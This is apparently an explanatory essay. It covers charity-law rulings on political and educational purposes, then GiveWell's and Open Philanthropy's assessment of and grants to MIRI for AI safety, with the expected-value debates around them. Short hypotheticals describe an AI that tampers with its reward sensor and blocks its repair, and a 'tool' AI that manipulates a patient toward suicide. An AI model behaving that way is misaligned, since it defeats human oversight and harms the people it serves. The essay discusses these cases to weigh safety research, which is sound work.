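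Two scholars gave evidence for RENSEP. The tribunal called their testimony "somewhat vague and contradictory" and complained that they offered little empirical evidence, but did not specify how much would have been enough or of what kind. It relied heavily on an old case about whether a geologists' association benefited the public or mainly its members. Figures on how many outsiders used RENSEP's publications and attended its events might therefore have helped, as might examples of research that scholars elsewhere had taken up.

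RENSEP also argued that the Commission had already registered other organisations concerned with some of the same beliefs. The tribunal replied that each appeal must be decided on its own facts. It also rejected the argument that the Commission could register RENSEP first and police it afterwards. The result was rather harsh for an academic network, since scholars often disagree about where their field ends. A narrower object might have fared better, as the tribunal accepted that there may have been "some scope" for registration if RENSEP had confined itself to education in the settled legal sense.

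### Why English courts do not judge changes in the law

English law does not treat political purposes, including changing the law, as charitable. The House of Lords stated this rule in *Bowman v Secular Society* (1917) and applied it in 1947 to the National Anti-Vivisection Society, which wanted Parliament to ban experiments on live animals. In *McGovern v Attorney General*, a case reported in 1982 about Amnesty International's charitable trust, Mr Justice Slade held that changing a foreign law or reversing a foreign government's policy is also a political purpose. He included furthering the interests of a political party in his list of such purposes.

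The Charity Commission's *The Human Dignity Trust* (2013) sets out the reasoning. Courts have no way to tell whether a change in the law would be an improvement, and they have to assume that the existing law is right. Even if a judge were convinced that a reform was desirable, the decision would belong to Parliament. A court may also have to supervise a charity's trust as a last resort, which would be awkward if the charity existed to undo the law that the court enforces.

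Moral conviction does not remove the need to show public benefit. In the vivisection case, the society claimed that abolishing vivisection would bring moral benefits. The Lords held that they had to weigh these claimed benefits against the proven practical benefits to people of animal experiments.

Trusts to change foreign laws raise a slightly different difficulty. Mr Justice Slade accepted that an English court need not assume that a foreign law is just, but said it could not tell how a reform would affect a society with a different history, or whether supporting the reform would damage Britain's relations with that country. He gave the example of a trust to abolish the death penalty for adultery in countries that apply Islamic law. An English court would have to apply either English standards, which might not suit local conditions, or local standards "of which it knew little or nothing".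 It might therefore have to refuse charitable status even if the judge thought the penalty unjust.

The rule applies to an organisation's purposes, and its activities are less restricted. Under the Commission's guidance, a charity may devote most or all of its resources to political campaigning for a period if this is a suitable way to achieve its charitable purpose.

### Enforcing rights that already exist

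The Human Dignity Trust supports legal challenges to laws that criminalise private homosexual conduct between consenting adults. The Commission refused to register it in 2012 and again, after a review, in 2013. It praised the trust's work but thought the trust's real aim was to change foreign laws. The trust stated on its website that it worked for decriminalisation. The Commission called the decision very difficult.

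The Human Dignity Trust appealed, arguing that a law that conflicts with a country's constitution is already void, so a court that strikes it down does not change the law. In *The Human Dignity Trust v The Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2014), the First-tier Tribunal (Charity) did not fully adopt this argument, because it thought the contrast between upholding and changing the law did not suit constitutional rights very well. But it agreed that the trust's purpose was not political.

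Their reasoning depended on where the trust worked. Mr Justice Slade had worried that courts would usurp the role of a supreme Parliament. But the trust brought cases only where a state had given a domestic court or an international tribunal the power to test its laws against higher rights. According to the trust's expert witness, 82 countries criminalised the conduct in question, and all but nine of them had some form of constitutional supremacy.

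An English judge could also assess the benefit, because the question was whether it was beneficial for a competent court to settle what rights Jamaicans already had, not whether Jamaica ought to change its criminal law. There was evidence that individuals could obtain redress and that everyone else would gain from having their rights clarified. The trust's chief executive also cited a UN report in which one in four gay men had HIV in countries that criminalised homosexuality, against one in 15 elsewhere. Those figures don't prove that the laws cause infections, since the countries differ in many other ways, but the Commission offered no evidence of harm. It suggested that the laws reflected deeply held local views, but the trust produced academic research that traced most of the laws to British colonial rule.

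The decision sets no precedent, and the First-tier Tribunal (Charity)'s *Press Summary* (2014) stresses that it applies only to the facts of that case. The general rule against political purposes still applies in England.

### Advocacy for a contested view

New Zealand's Supreme Court stopped automatically excluding political purposes from charitable status in a 2014 case about Greenpeace. Courts there now consider the end an organisation advocates, the means it uses and the manner in which it promotes its cause. But the Supreme Court said that promoting a cause would often, perhaps most often, still not be charitable. It applied this approach in *Attorney-General v Family First New Zealand* (2022).

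Family First campaigns for what it calls the natural family, founded on marriage between a man and a woman. It registered as a charity in 2007. The Board decided to remove it from the register in 2013, and again in 2017 after the High Court sent the case back. The High Court upheld the second decision, the Court of Appeal reversed it by two votes to one, and all five Supreme Court judges restored the Board's decision.

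Family First began by arguing that judges should look only at its trust deed, which mentioned research and educating the public. It relied on the cryonics ruling, in which Justice Ellis had held that activities matter only if an organisation's documents are unclear or its conduct contradicts them. The Supreme Court disagreed, because New Zealand's Charities Act requires the regulator to consider activities in every case. The court therefore examined Family First's website, publications and submissions to Parliament.

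The best evidence of an educational purpose was 17 research reports, on subjects from screen time to euthanasia. The government accepted that all of them had some educational value, so it did not dispute that they met the low threshold from the cryonics case, but it argued that they were propaganda.

The court did not require educators to be neutral about their conclusions. An organisation may explain a point of view and the case for it, and hope that people will agree, but it may not set out to convert them. Promoting a single viewpoint is a strong sign that an organisation is trying to convert people, though it does not automatically disqualify the organisation. The court thought the best way to judge was usually to look at the organisation's methods, particularly whether its material was balanced and reasonably objective.

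Many of Family First's reports failed this test. Its director often asked authors for a "New Zealand version" of a report that a like-minded group had published overseas. The report on euthanasia had separate sections for and against legalisation, but it rebutted each argument in favour immediately after stating it, so the section against mostly repeated those rebuttals. Family First also ran what it called a virtual reading room on its website. This included articles by opponents, but the court thought much of the material reinforced the organisation's own position. When the regulator asked how it spent its time, Family First said 75% went to advocacy and the rest to administration, fundraising and managing its database, and did not mention education.

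Family First could still have qualified if its cause benefited the community in a way analogous to recognised charities. The Supreme Court agreed that promoting the family as the foundation of a stable society could be charitable. But Family First promoted one kind of family at the expense of others, and the court held that a discriminatory purpose is incompatible with charity. Family First also campaigned on abortion, euthanasia, prostitution and censorship. The Court of Appeal had treated these campaigns as part of Family First's support for families, but the Supreme Court saw them as separate political issues, on which a court cannot tell whether either side's success would benefit the public.

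Bob McCoskrie, Family First's chief executive, called the ruling "a sad day for the freedom of speech and belief", according to Scoop's *Family First Deregistered* (2022). The court had already held that losing charitable status does not stop an organisation from expressing its views, and that freedom of expression does not include a right to a tax exemption.

A more troubling objection is that the law might favour some opinions over others. McCoskrie had listed several registered charities that took the opposite side on abortion, cannabis, gender identity and gay marriage. The court replied that the same test applied to both sides, and that those charities might be campaigning only as an incidental part of some recognised purpose, or to advance human rights. This does not fully answer the objection, because advocacy for human rights or the environment can be charitable in itself. Justice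 Williams, who wrote separately, also suggested that a cause is self-evidently charitable when the community broadly agrees on its value, a test that makes it easier for popular causes to qualify. He acknowledged that judges have tended to come from a narrow range of social backgrounds and that some may not be up to the task.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Whether a subject was clearly defined mattered more than whether it was conventional. Human rights are at least as broad a subject as esotericism, and the tribunal in the Human Dignity Trust case accepted that the concept keeps evolving. But the trust's objects tied the concept to publicly available texts, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and later UN conventions. RENSEP had no equivalent text to define the limits of esotericism. Cryonics is an unusual subject, but nobody was in much doubt about what the foundations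 would study.

Research done with sound methods can count as educational even if a campaigner pays for it. In 2020, New Zealand's High Court accepted that Greenpeace advanced education when it commissioned independent scientific research and put it online. The research used standard industry modelling and was reviewed by a qualified outsider. Greenpeace's later use of the results in its campaigns did not change the court's view. Family First had one report of similar quality, in which an economic research institute put the cost of family breakdown and falling marriage rates at more than NZ$1 billion a year. The High Court praised it as independent and peer reviewed, but one such report could not make up for the character of the others.

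Publication was necessary but did little to decide these cases. The cryonics foundations' claim to be advancing education would have been much weaker if they had kept their results private. But publication was not enough for Family First, which put its reports online and distributed some in schools and churches, or for RENSEP, which also proposed to publish its work.

Whether Family First treated opposing views fairly was decisive in its case. Justice Williams required fair treatment because one-sided material does not equip readers to make up their own minds and can divide a community whose members disagree. He thought an advocate could argue for one perspective and still educate, if it acknowledged others "fairly and respectfully". The Human Dignity Trust did not have to present the case for criminalising homosexuality, because it relied on human rights and the administration of the law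 instead of education. The governments it opposed could make that case themselves in court.

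## GiveWell's review of the Singularity Institute and the grants that followed

GiveWell is an American charity evaluator that mostly recommends health charities in poor countries and prefers those with strong evidence that donations do a lot of good. Its readers repeatedly asked it to assess the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that wanted to make sure the first AI more intelligent than humans would be safe. The institute was founded in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its charitable status was not in doubt, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, mentioned in 2012 that it had recently passed an IRS audit. GiveWell had to decide whether donors should choose it over other charities.

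Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, thought early on that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them. But he wrote in a GiveWell blog post (2010) that he did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors. He gave his full reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), which he posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with the institute's supporters. GiveWell supported the decision not to recommend the institute, but the arguments were Karnofsky's own.

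### Objections to the institute's plan

As Karnofsky understood it, the institute thought that within 20 to 100 years someone might build an AI vastly more intelligent than people. The AI would try to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is, and people would not be able to stop it. Almost any utility function would lead to disaster, because the things people value are a tiny part of what an AI could pursue. The institute therefore wanted to develop the theory of "Friendly" AI, whose utility function would reasonably match what people want, before anyone built an AI without such a function.

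Karnofsky thought this plan was itself extremely dangerous. He put the chance of a catastrophe above 90% if the institute built and switched on a Friendly AI, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. The programmers might have formalised the wrong values, or the AI's model of the world might have flaws that became apparent only after it had changed its surroundings. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where experts still make mistakes in security proofs after decades of research. Unlike cryptographers, the institute could not learn from its mistakes, because by its own reasoning even a small one could be fatal.

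Karnofsky also thought it would be safer to build advanced AI as what he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who is free to ignore it. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the best action itself. He argued that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and that a very intelligent program probably could too. People could then use it to study how to build a safe agent and test their ideas by experiment, which might make any earlier theory of Friendliness unnecessary. The institute had published almost nothing about this possibility, and Karnofsky thought it might even make extinction more likely by encouraging people to build agents.

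Some supporters had told Karnofsky that people would build agents anyway, to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that security measures to stop such people would be more useful than the theory.

Finally, he thought the institute's scenario required too many things to be true at once. AI might improve gradually, and specialised programs might change the world so much that a theory written in 2012 became useless. Programmers might also find that they could not make a program intelligent without making it helpful, since they already judged programs like Siri by how helpful they were. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove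 meaningless or unimportant.

Such requirements quickly reduce a plan's chances. If a hypothetical plan depends on five assumptions, and each has a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Karnofsky was less troubled by some of the more common doubts, such as whether advanced AI was coming soon or whether it would attack people. If these had been the only problems, he would have found the institute's case strong.

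### Doubts about the organisation

The institute was attempting something new, so Karnofsky had to judge whether its staff were capable of it, and he was not impressed. They had published an enormous amount, but he could not find a clear answer to his main objections. The investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the institute, but Karnofsky had seen neither endorse its specific views. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but they lacked the business successes or major prizes that might have supported this. They appeared to spend much of their time on forum posts, rationality training and popular books.

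Karnofsky also criticised the institute's lack of feedback loops, meaning regular ways to find out whether work is succeeding. A company that makes a bad product soon learns this from its sales, but the institute had set few goals that an outsider could check. He suggested that it seek more impressive endorsements or develop harmless innovations that it could sell.

In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year, and Karnofsky had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

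He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than donating. He did think donors had a promising cause in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Donors who agreed could wait for better organisations to appear and meanwhile keep their money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they could recommend grants later.

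### Giving on a tiny chance of a vast payoff

Many supporters replied that, regardless of the institute's quality, its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, quoted one reason for this view in his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated, on conservative assumptions, that extinction would be worse than the loss of 10 million billion lives. By that estimate, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction would be worth 10 million lives.

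Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to use magic powers to harm a huge number of people unless he is given five dollars. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always name a number of victims large enough to make paying seem worthwhile.

Karnofsky had criticized such reasoning in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He argued that an estimate is only one piece of evidence, and that a donor should combine it with a prior, which is what the donor believed before seeing the estimate. Most people already do this with restaurants, where they would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than five stars from three.

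Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. Suppose a donor believes that the good done by a $1,000 gift varies between charities along a bell curve. Zero stands for an average charity, and 1 stands for a charity one standard deviation better, which puts it in the top 16%. Someone then estimates a particular charity's value at X, and the error in this estimate has a standard deviation of s. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, gives each figure a weight of one divided by its variance, which is the standard deviation squared. The revised value is

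(0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) ÷ (1 + 1/s²) = X ÷ (1 + s²).

An estimate of 10 with an error of 0.5 becomes 10 ÷ 1.25 = 8, so the donor can take it almost literally. If the error is 10, the same estimate becomes 10 ÷ 101, or about 0.1, which is barely better than an average charity.

For a very rough guess, Karnofsky assumed that the error was as large as the estimate itself. The revised value is then X ÷ (1 + X²), which falls once the estimate goes above 1:

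| Estimated value | Revised value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

A donor who follows this model takes a threat to harm one person more seriously than a threat to harm a billion.

A high estimate deserves more weight when other independent estimates agree with it. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* applies the same model to this case. If K equally rough, independent estimates all equal X, the revised value is KX ÷ (K + X²). A single estimate of 10 is revised to 0.099, but 100 independent estimates of 10 are revised to 1,000 ÷ 200 = 5. Karnofsky concluded that donors with poor information should examine a charity from as many angles as possible. Repeating a calculation with the same assumptions would not help, because the estimates would not be independent.

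These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Toby Ord, a philosopher who commented on the post, doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate. If it grew only with the square root of X, the formula would become X ÷ (1 + X), and a higher estimate would never lower a charity's revised value, which would still stay below 1. Karnofsky replied that a wild guess is about equally likely to be worthless whatever its size, which requires the error to grow in proportion to the estimate.

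Carl Shulman, who later helped with the institute's response to Karnofsky, objected to using a bell curve as the prior for how effective charities are. Under that prior, the chance that a charity is more than seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Even in hindsight, a donor with this prior could not believe that the smallpox vaccine did far more good than most charity.

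Shulman also derived an absurd conclusion from the prior. If humanity has a long future, some work to prevent extinction, such as tracking dangerous asteroids, must be immensely valuable. The prior rules out such value, so anyone who accepts it must conclude that humanity is doomed.

Karnofsky agreed that a bell curve was unrealistic for the number of lives saved, and suggested using one for its logarithm instead, which allows much larger values. Shulman and Ord thought even this was too narrow, and they seem to be right about the strict model. It is still sensible to discount a rough guess, but a prior that dismisses both a mugger's threat and a smallpox vaccine is too sceptical, because a donor needs to be able to tell them apart.

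The institute's leaders did not argue that a tiny chance of a large impact justified funding it. Karnofsky noted that Yudkowsky and others rejected that argument, and Muehlhauser maintained that the chance was not tiny. They disagreed with Karnofsky mainly about how likely the institute was to make a difference.

### The institute's replies

Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that an AI that only suggests plans sounds safe when described in English, but someone still has to write the mathematics that decides which plans to suggest and how to explain them. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The AI replies, accurately, that death is unavoidable, because it has predicted that the patient will commit suicide on hearing this, which gets rid of the disease at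 no cost. Yudkowsky added that people might be unable to check the AI's advice. A chess computer's full reason for a move, for instance, is a search through billions of possible sequences.

A team would therefore need much the same skills to build a safe tool as a safe agent. Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for human approval, since cars adjust their fuel mix without asking the driver and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought it unfair to blame the institute for neglecting tools, because prominent AI researchers had proposed many other solutions and hardly any had thought of this one.

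Muehlhauser responded to the remaining objections. He agreed that a Friendly AI would be very hard to build, but thought that not trying would almost certainly lead to an Unfriendly one. He argued that building tool AIs would not remove the danger, because agents are more powerful and people have an incentive to build them. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent.

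He also described the institute's purpose more broadly than Karnofsky had. He said it aimed to train experts in how the mathematics of an AI affects the things people value, rather than bet on one design decades in advance. These experts would also judge which research was likely to become obsolete. In his view, the case for training them held even without a sudden leap in AI, provided that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they might not do what people wanted, and that work done now could improve the odds.

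Muehlhauser conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its leaders had often been irrational about management. He said that two former employees had committed the theft, and that the institute had won judgments against both but had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. At least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly, he said. The institute had concentrated on building a movement, he explained, because a proper research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, which it could not raise without more supporters.

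The replies were strongest on tools. They showed that a tool could be dangerous, though not that it would be as dangerous as an agent, and Yudkowsky accepted that there might be some difference. Later events partly supported both sides. AI companies now sell models that work as agents, as Muehlhauser's argument about incentives would suggest. But many of these companies first released chatbots that mostly answered questions, and they learned a lot from testing them, which is closer to what Karnofsky had recommended.

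Muehlhauser's broader account of the mission was less successful. Karnofsky answered that donors can hold a narrow project to specific results, but a broad mission requires them to trust the organisation, so the organisation needs a more impressive record. He also wanted to compare the institute with every charity that asks for donations, while its leaders mostly compared it with other groups concerned about AI. Their comparison would suit donors who had already decided to give to AI safety, but many of GiveWell's readers had not and could have paid for malaria nets instead.

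### Karnofsky's change of mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell and had made AI risk one of its priorities. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had once guessed AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying about AI risk and did not bother to argue with people who did. He had thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of those reasons. He changed his view as he got to know AI researchers better, saw how people received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of a safety conference in Puerto Rico.

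He had also changed his mind about the potential of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and about how much weight to give metrics and feedback loops. In 2012 he had criticized the institute for lacking these. He discussed both changes at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

Karnofsky published his account on 6 September 2016. On the same day, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest MIRI had received. Karnofsky now thought AI risk was much more important than he had before, but he and his colleagues still had strong reservations about MIRI's research.

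### How reviewers judged the papers

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent work and received four papers and one unpublished result. All five belonged to Agent Foundations, a highly theoretical research programme on how to design reliable AI systems. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi might assign a 10% probability that it is a seven. The remaining paper was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

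Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each paper. The four included Amodei and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Open Philanthropy preferred work by MIRI's newer staff, partly because Christiano might have collaborated on some of the older papers. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's plans. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their impressions.

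The reviewers generally thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The one clear exception was the outside reviewer of the paper on self-reference, who was impressed and thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers thought the work as a whole was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and that a supervised student would have done substantially better.

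Most of the advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They largely agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. This now looks like the more serious criticism, since the most capable models are built with deep learning.

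MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If that was right, the unfavourable reviews were not much evidence against the research. But they also gave Open Philanthropy no evidence for it, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to check. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, welcomed the reviews as a valuable record of expert opinion and responded publicly in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The reviews of the three finished papers are in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

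### Why MIRI received the money

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, because it had doubts about the research. It instead gave $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, but admitted that one could make a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year.

Open Philanthropy was not very confident in its assessment. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. If the research was better than it looked, MIRI would need a funder like Open Philanthropy, since traditional sources were unlikely to support it. The grant might also bring more researchers into AI safety. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard safety methods, and Open Philanthropy thought it useful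 for some people to focus on how those methods could fail.

Part of the case for the grant was MIRI's past work. MIRI had written in depth about value alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that agree with human values, as early as 2001, when few others paid attention. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers generally agreed that MIRI should receive some support in recognition of this. Although a grant in 2016 could not change what MIRI wrote in 2001, rewarding such work might encourage others to start before funding is available. Open Philanthropy also took MIRI's record as a sign that it might do good again in unexpected ways. A smaller part of the grant was in recognition of the time that MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

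Open Philanthropy still worried about possible harm. It believed MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of value alignment, or reluctant to work on AI risk for fear of being associated with MIRI.

A year later, sooner than it had expected, Open Philanthropy (2017) raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. A highly regarded machine learning researcher interested in AI safety had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty. MIRI had not written up this result in time for outside review in 2016. On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made several more grants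 in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like too strong an endorsement.

This sounds similar to the argument from tiny probabilities that Karnofsky had rejected, but a nontrivial chance is larger than a tiny one, and a credible expert now supported it. The grant also fitted Open Philanthropy's policy of hits-based giving. Still, one enthusiastic review is weak evidence for a commitment seven times as large, because a funder that consults enough experts will probably find one who likes the work.

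In June 2018, MIRI received a further $150,000 for stipends to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2018). A grant of $2,652,500 over two years followed in February 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). A committee on support for effective altruism handled the 2019 grant, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. In April 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended about $7.7 million more over two years, MIRI's largest grant up to then. The five grants came to about $14.8 million in total.

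### A donor's yearly comparison

Few individual donors could commission a dozen expert reviews. Between 2016 and 2021, a donor writing as Larks tried to help them with a yearly comparison of AI safety organisations. Larks hoped to do for these groups roughly what GiveWell does for health charities, or what a securities analyst does for investors. Larks read each organisation's research from the past year, judged it against the budget, and then checked the reserves to see how urgently the organisation needed money. Larks sometimes encrypted the final choice of donations with a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

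This approach worked only for organisations that published their research. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default. Larks had donated to MIRI for years but declined to that year because there was too little to assess. Open Philanthropy made its $2,652,500 grant a few months after the announcement. A large funder can speak to staff at length and ask for confidential information, but small donors usually have to rely on public information.

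Published research is also an imperfect measure of benefit. Larks could judge whether a paper was good and what it had cost, but not how much it had reduced the chance of a catastrophe. An organisation that spent its time advising officials in private might look unproductive by this measure even if its advice was valuable.

### MIRI's case to donors now

MIRI used to ask donors mainly to support mathematical research, but in 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for an international halt to developing AI far more intelligent than people.

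In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million. Jaan Tallinn, who has long backed the fund, was already supporting the institute in 2011, when he and Karnofsky debated its views at length.

Donors can now check some results, such as how many people read the book and whether politicians take up its proposals, without understanding advanced mathematics. They still have to decide whether a halt is achievable, whether it would prevent a disaster, and how much MIRI increases the chance of a halt. The change also brings MIRI closer to the limits on lobbying by 501(c)(3) organisations.

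## How Coefficient Giving chooses AI safety grants

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It is a limited liability company rather than an ordinary charity, and has several affiliated tax-exempt nonprofits, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. It gave MIRI five grants totaling about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020, and reports committing $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone.

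Coefficient Giving's methods go back to essays Holden Karnofsky published in 2016 on accepting failure, AI as a philanthropic cause, and splitting a budget among causes that are hard to compare.

### Betting on rare successes

Karnofsky compared hits-based giving to venture capital (Open Philanthropy, 2017). A donor might make ten big bets, see nine "fail miserably and even comically", and still do well overall if the tenth goes well enough.

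Suppose a donor funds ten projects at $1 million each, and the only one that succeeds does as much good as $50 million given to ordinary charities. The donor has done five times as much good as ordinary charities would have done with the same $10 million. A donor who approved only projects that would probably work would have turned down all ten.

Coefficient Giving supports the idea of hits-based giving with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving about a billion lives. Katharine McCormick funded the research behind the contraceptive pill when the medical establishment mostly avoided it, and the March of Dimes backed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine despite scientists' doubts. These examples show that hits happen, but not how often, because they leave out the donors whose unusual ideas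 failed. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, offered $1,500 to anyone who would study the question.

Open Philanthropy accepted that it would sometimes back ideas that contradict expert opinion and have little clear evidence behind them, and that it might look overconfident as a result. It also gave up an easy way to judge its own performance. If ten independent grants each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a good funder could easily have no successes and a poor one could have some by luck. Karnofsky had once criticized the Singularity Institute for having no regular way to tell whether it was succeeding, and a hits-based funder has much the same problem.

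### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving chooses causes by three criteria before it looks at individual grants. A cause is important if progress on it would make a great difference, neglected if few others are paying for it, and tractable if more money could achieve something. Karnofsky applied these criteria to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

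He based its importance on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was moderately confident that the chance of it arriving within 20 years was at least 10%, and highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. He expected AI to do good on balance but worried that terrorists or authoritarian rulers might misuse it, or that it might cause a catastrophic accident by pursuing a goal its programmers did not intend.

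To show how such an accident could begin, he gave the example of a program that learns to play Atari games from a reward signal based on its score. A much more capable system, acting in the real world, might discover how to tamper with the sensor that reports its reward and then try to stop anyone from repairing the sensor. It might look safe in testing because it would need a lot of experience of the world to find this strategy. Karnofsky did not think a global catastrophe of this kind was very likely, but he considered the stakes high enough for it to matter. He gave less priority to job losses, which he expected to develop more gradually and to attract more attention from others.

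Work on AI risk also seemed neglected. Companies and universities spent heavily on making AI more capable, but only a few organisations focused on the risks, and most of them had ties to effective altruism. The one comparably large private donor he knew of, Elon Musk, was turning his attention to OpenAI.

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He worried that transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and that its designers might use methods so different from those of 2016 that early safety research would be useless. He became more optimistic partly because he now took seriously the possibility of transformative AI within 20 years, and partly because researchers had described to him concrete problems that people could already work on. Even if the resulting papers proved irrelevant, the money would help train people who might be useful later.

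To test these views, Open Philanthropy asked to talk with 35 AI researchers it did not know well and spoke with 25 of them. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. But a few prominent researchers it suspected were sceptics declined to talk, so the sample probably made the plan look more popular than it was. Karnofsky admitted that he and his colleagues might be in an "echo chamber" of like-minded advisers.

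His forecast now looks cautious, since many experts think transformative AI could arrive within a few years. The case that AI safety is neglected was strong in 2016 but has weakened, largely because his own organisation and others have rapidly increased their funding over the ten years since.

### Comparing a grant with the last dollar

Open Philanthropy compared proposed grants with its "last dollar", the least valuable dollar it would eventually give from its available capital. If a grant would do less good per dollar than that, Open Philanthropy should keep the money for a better one. In December 2016, it guessed that its last dollar would do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities at the time. It called this guess "very tentative, unstable", and it had taken a different position a year earlier.

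An invented grant of $10 million to a research group shows how the comparison works. Suppose there is a 5% risk that AI kills everyone. If the research succeeds, it will remove one thousandth of that risk, and it has a 2% chance of success. With 8 billion people alive, the expected benefit is

8,000,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 8,000 lives,

or one life for every $1,250. Assume that the last dollar is about as good as a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, cited GiveWell's estimate that this charity could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. If each person saved gains 50 years, that makes $5,000 per life, so $10 million would save 2,000 people. The research looks four times as good.

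The formula multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold:

| Input changed | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (5%) | 800 lives | 80,000 lives |
| Share of the risk removed (1 in 1,000) | 800 lives | 80,000 lives |
| Chance of success (2%) | 800 lives | 80,000 lives |
| All three | 8 lives | 8 million lives |

Cutting a single input tenfold is enough to make the malaria charity the better choice. When all three inputs change together, the highest answer is a million times the lowest. Tenfold errors are quite plausible, since Karnofsky himself gave two figures for the chance of transformative AI, 10% and 1%, depending on how confident he wanted to be.

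The formula also leaves out the chance of harm. Suppose the research had a 3% chance of raising the risk by as much as success would lower it. The net chance of a benefit would be 2% − 3%, or −1%, and the grant would cause an expected 4,000 deaths.

Karnofsky described a much less exact procedure for real grants. Where possible, he and his colleagues roughly compared a grant with giving cash directly to poor people. Otherwise they asked, for example, whether the grant was reasonably likely to strengthen an important part of the field. They funded "reasonably strong" proposals in causes that seemed especially promising or neglected, and looked for "very strong" ones elsewhere. Competent people could easily disagree about these judgements of quality.

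### Dividing the budget among worldviews

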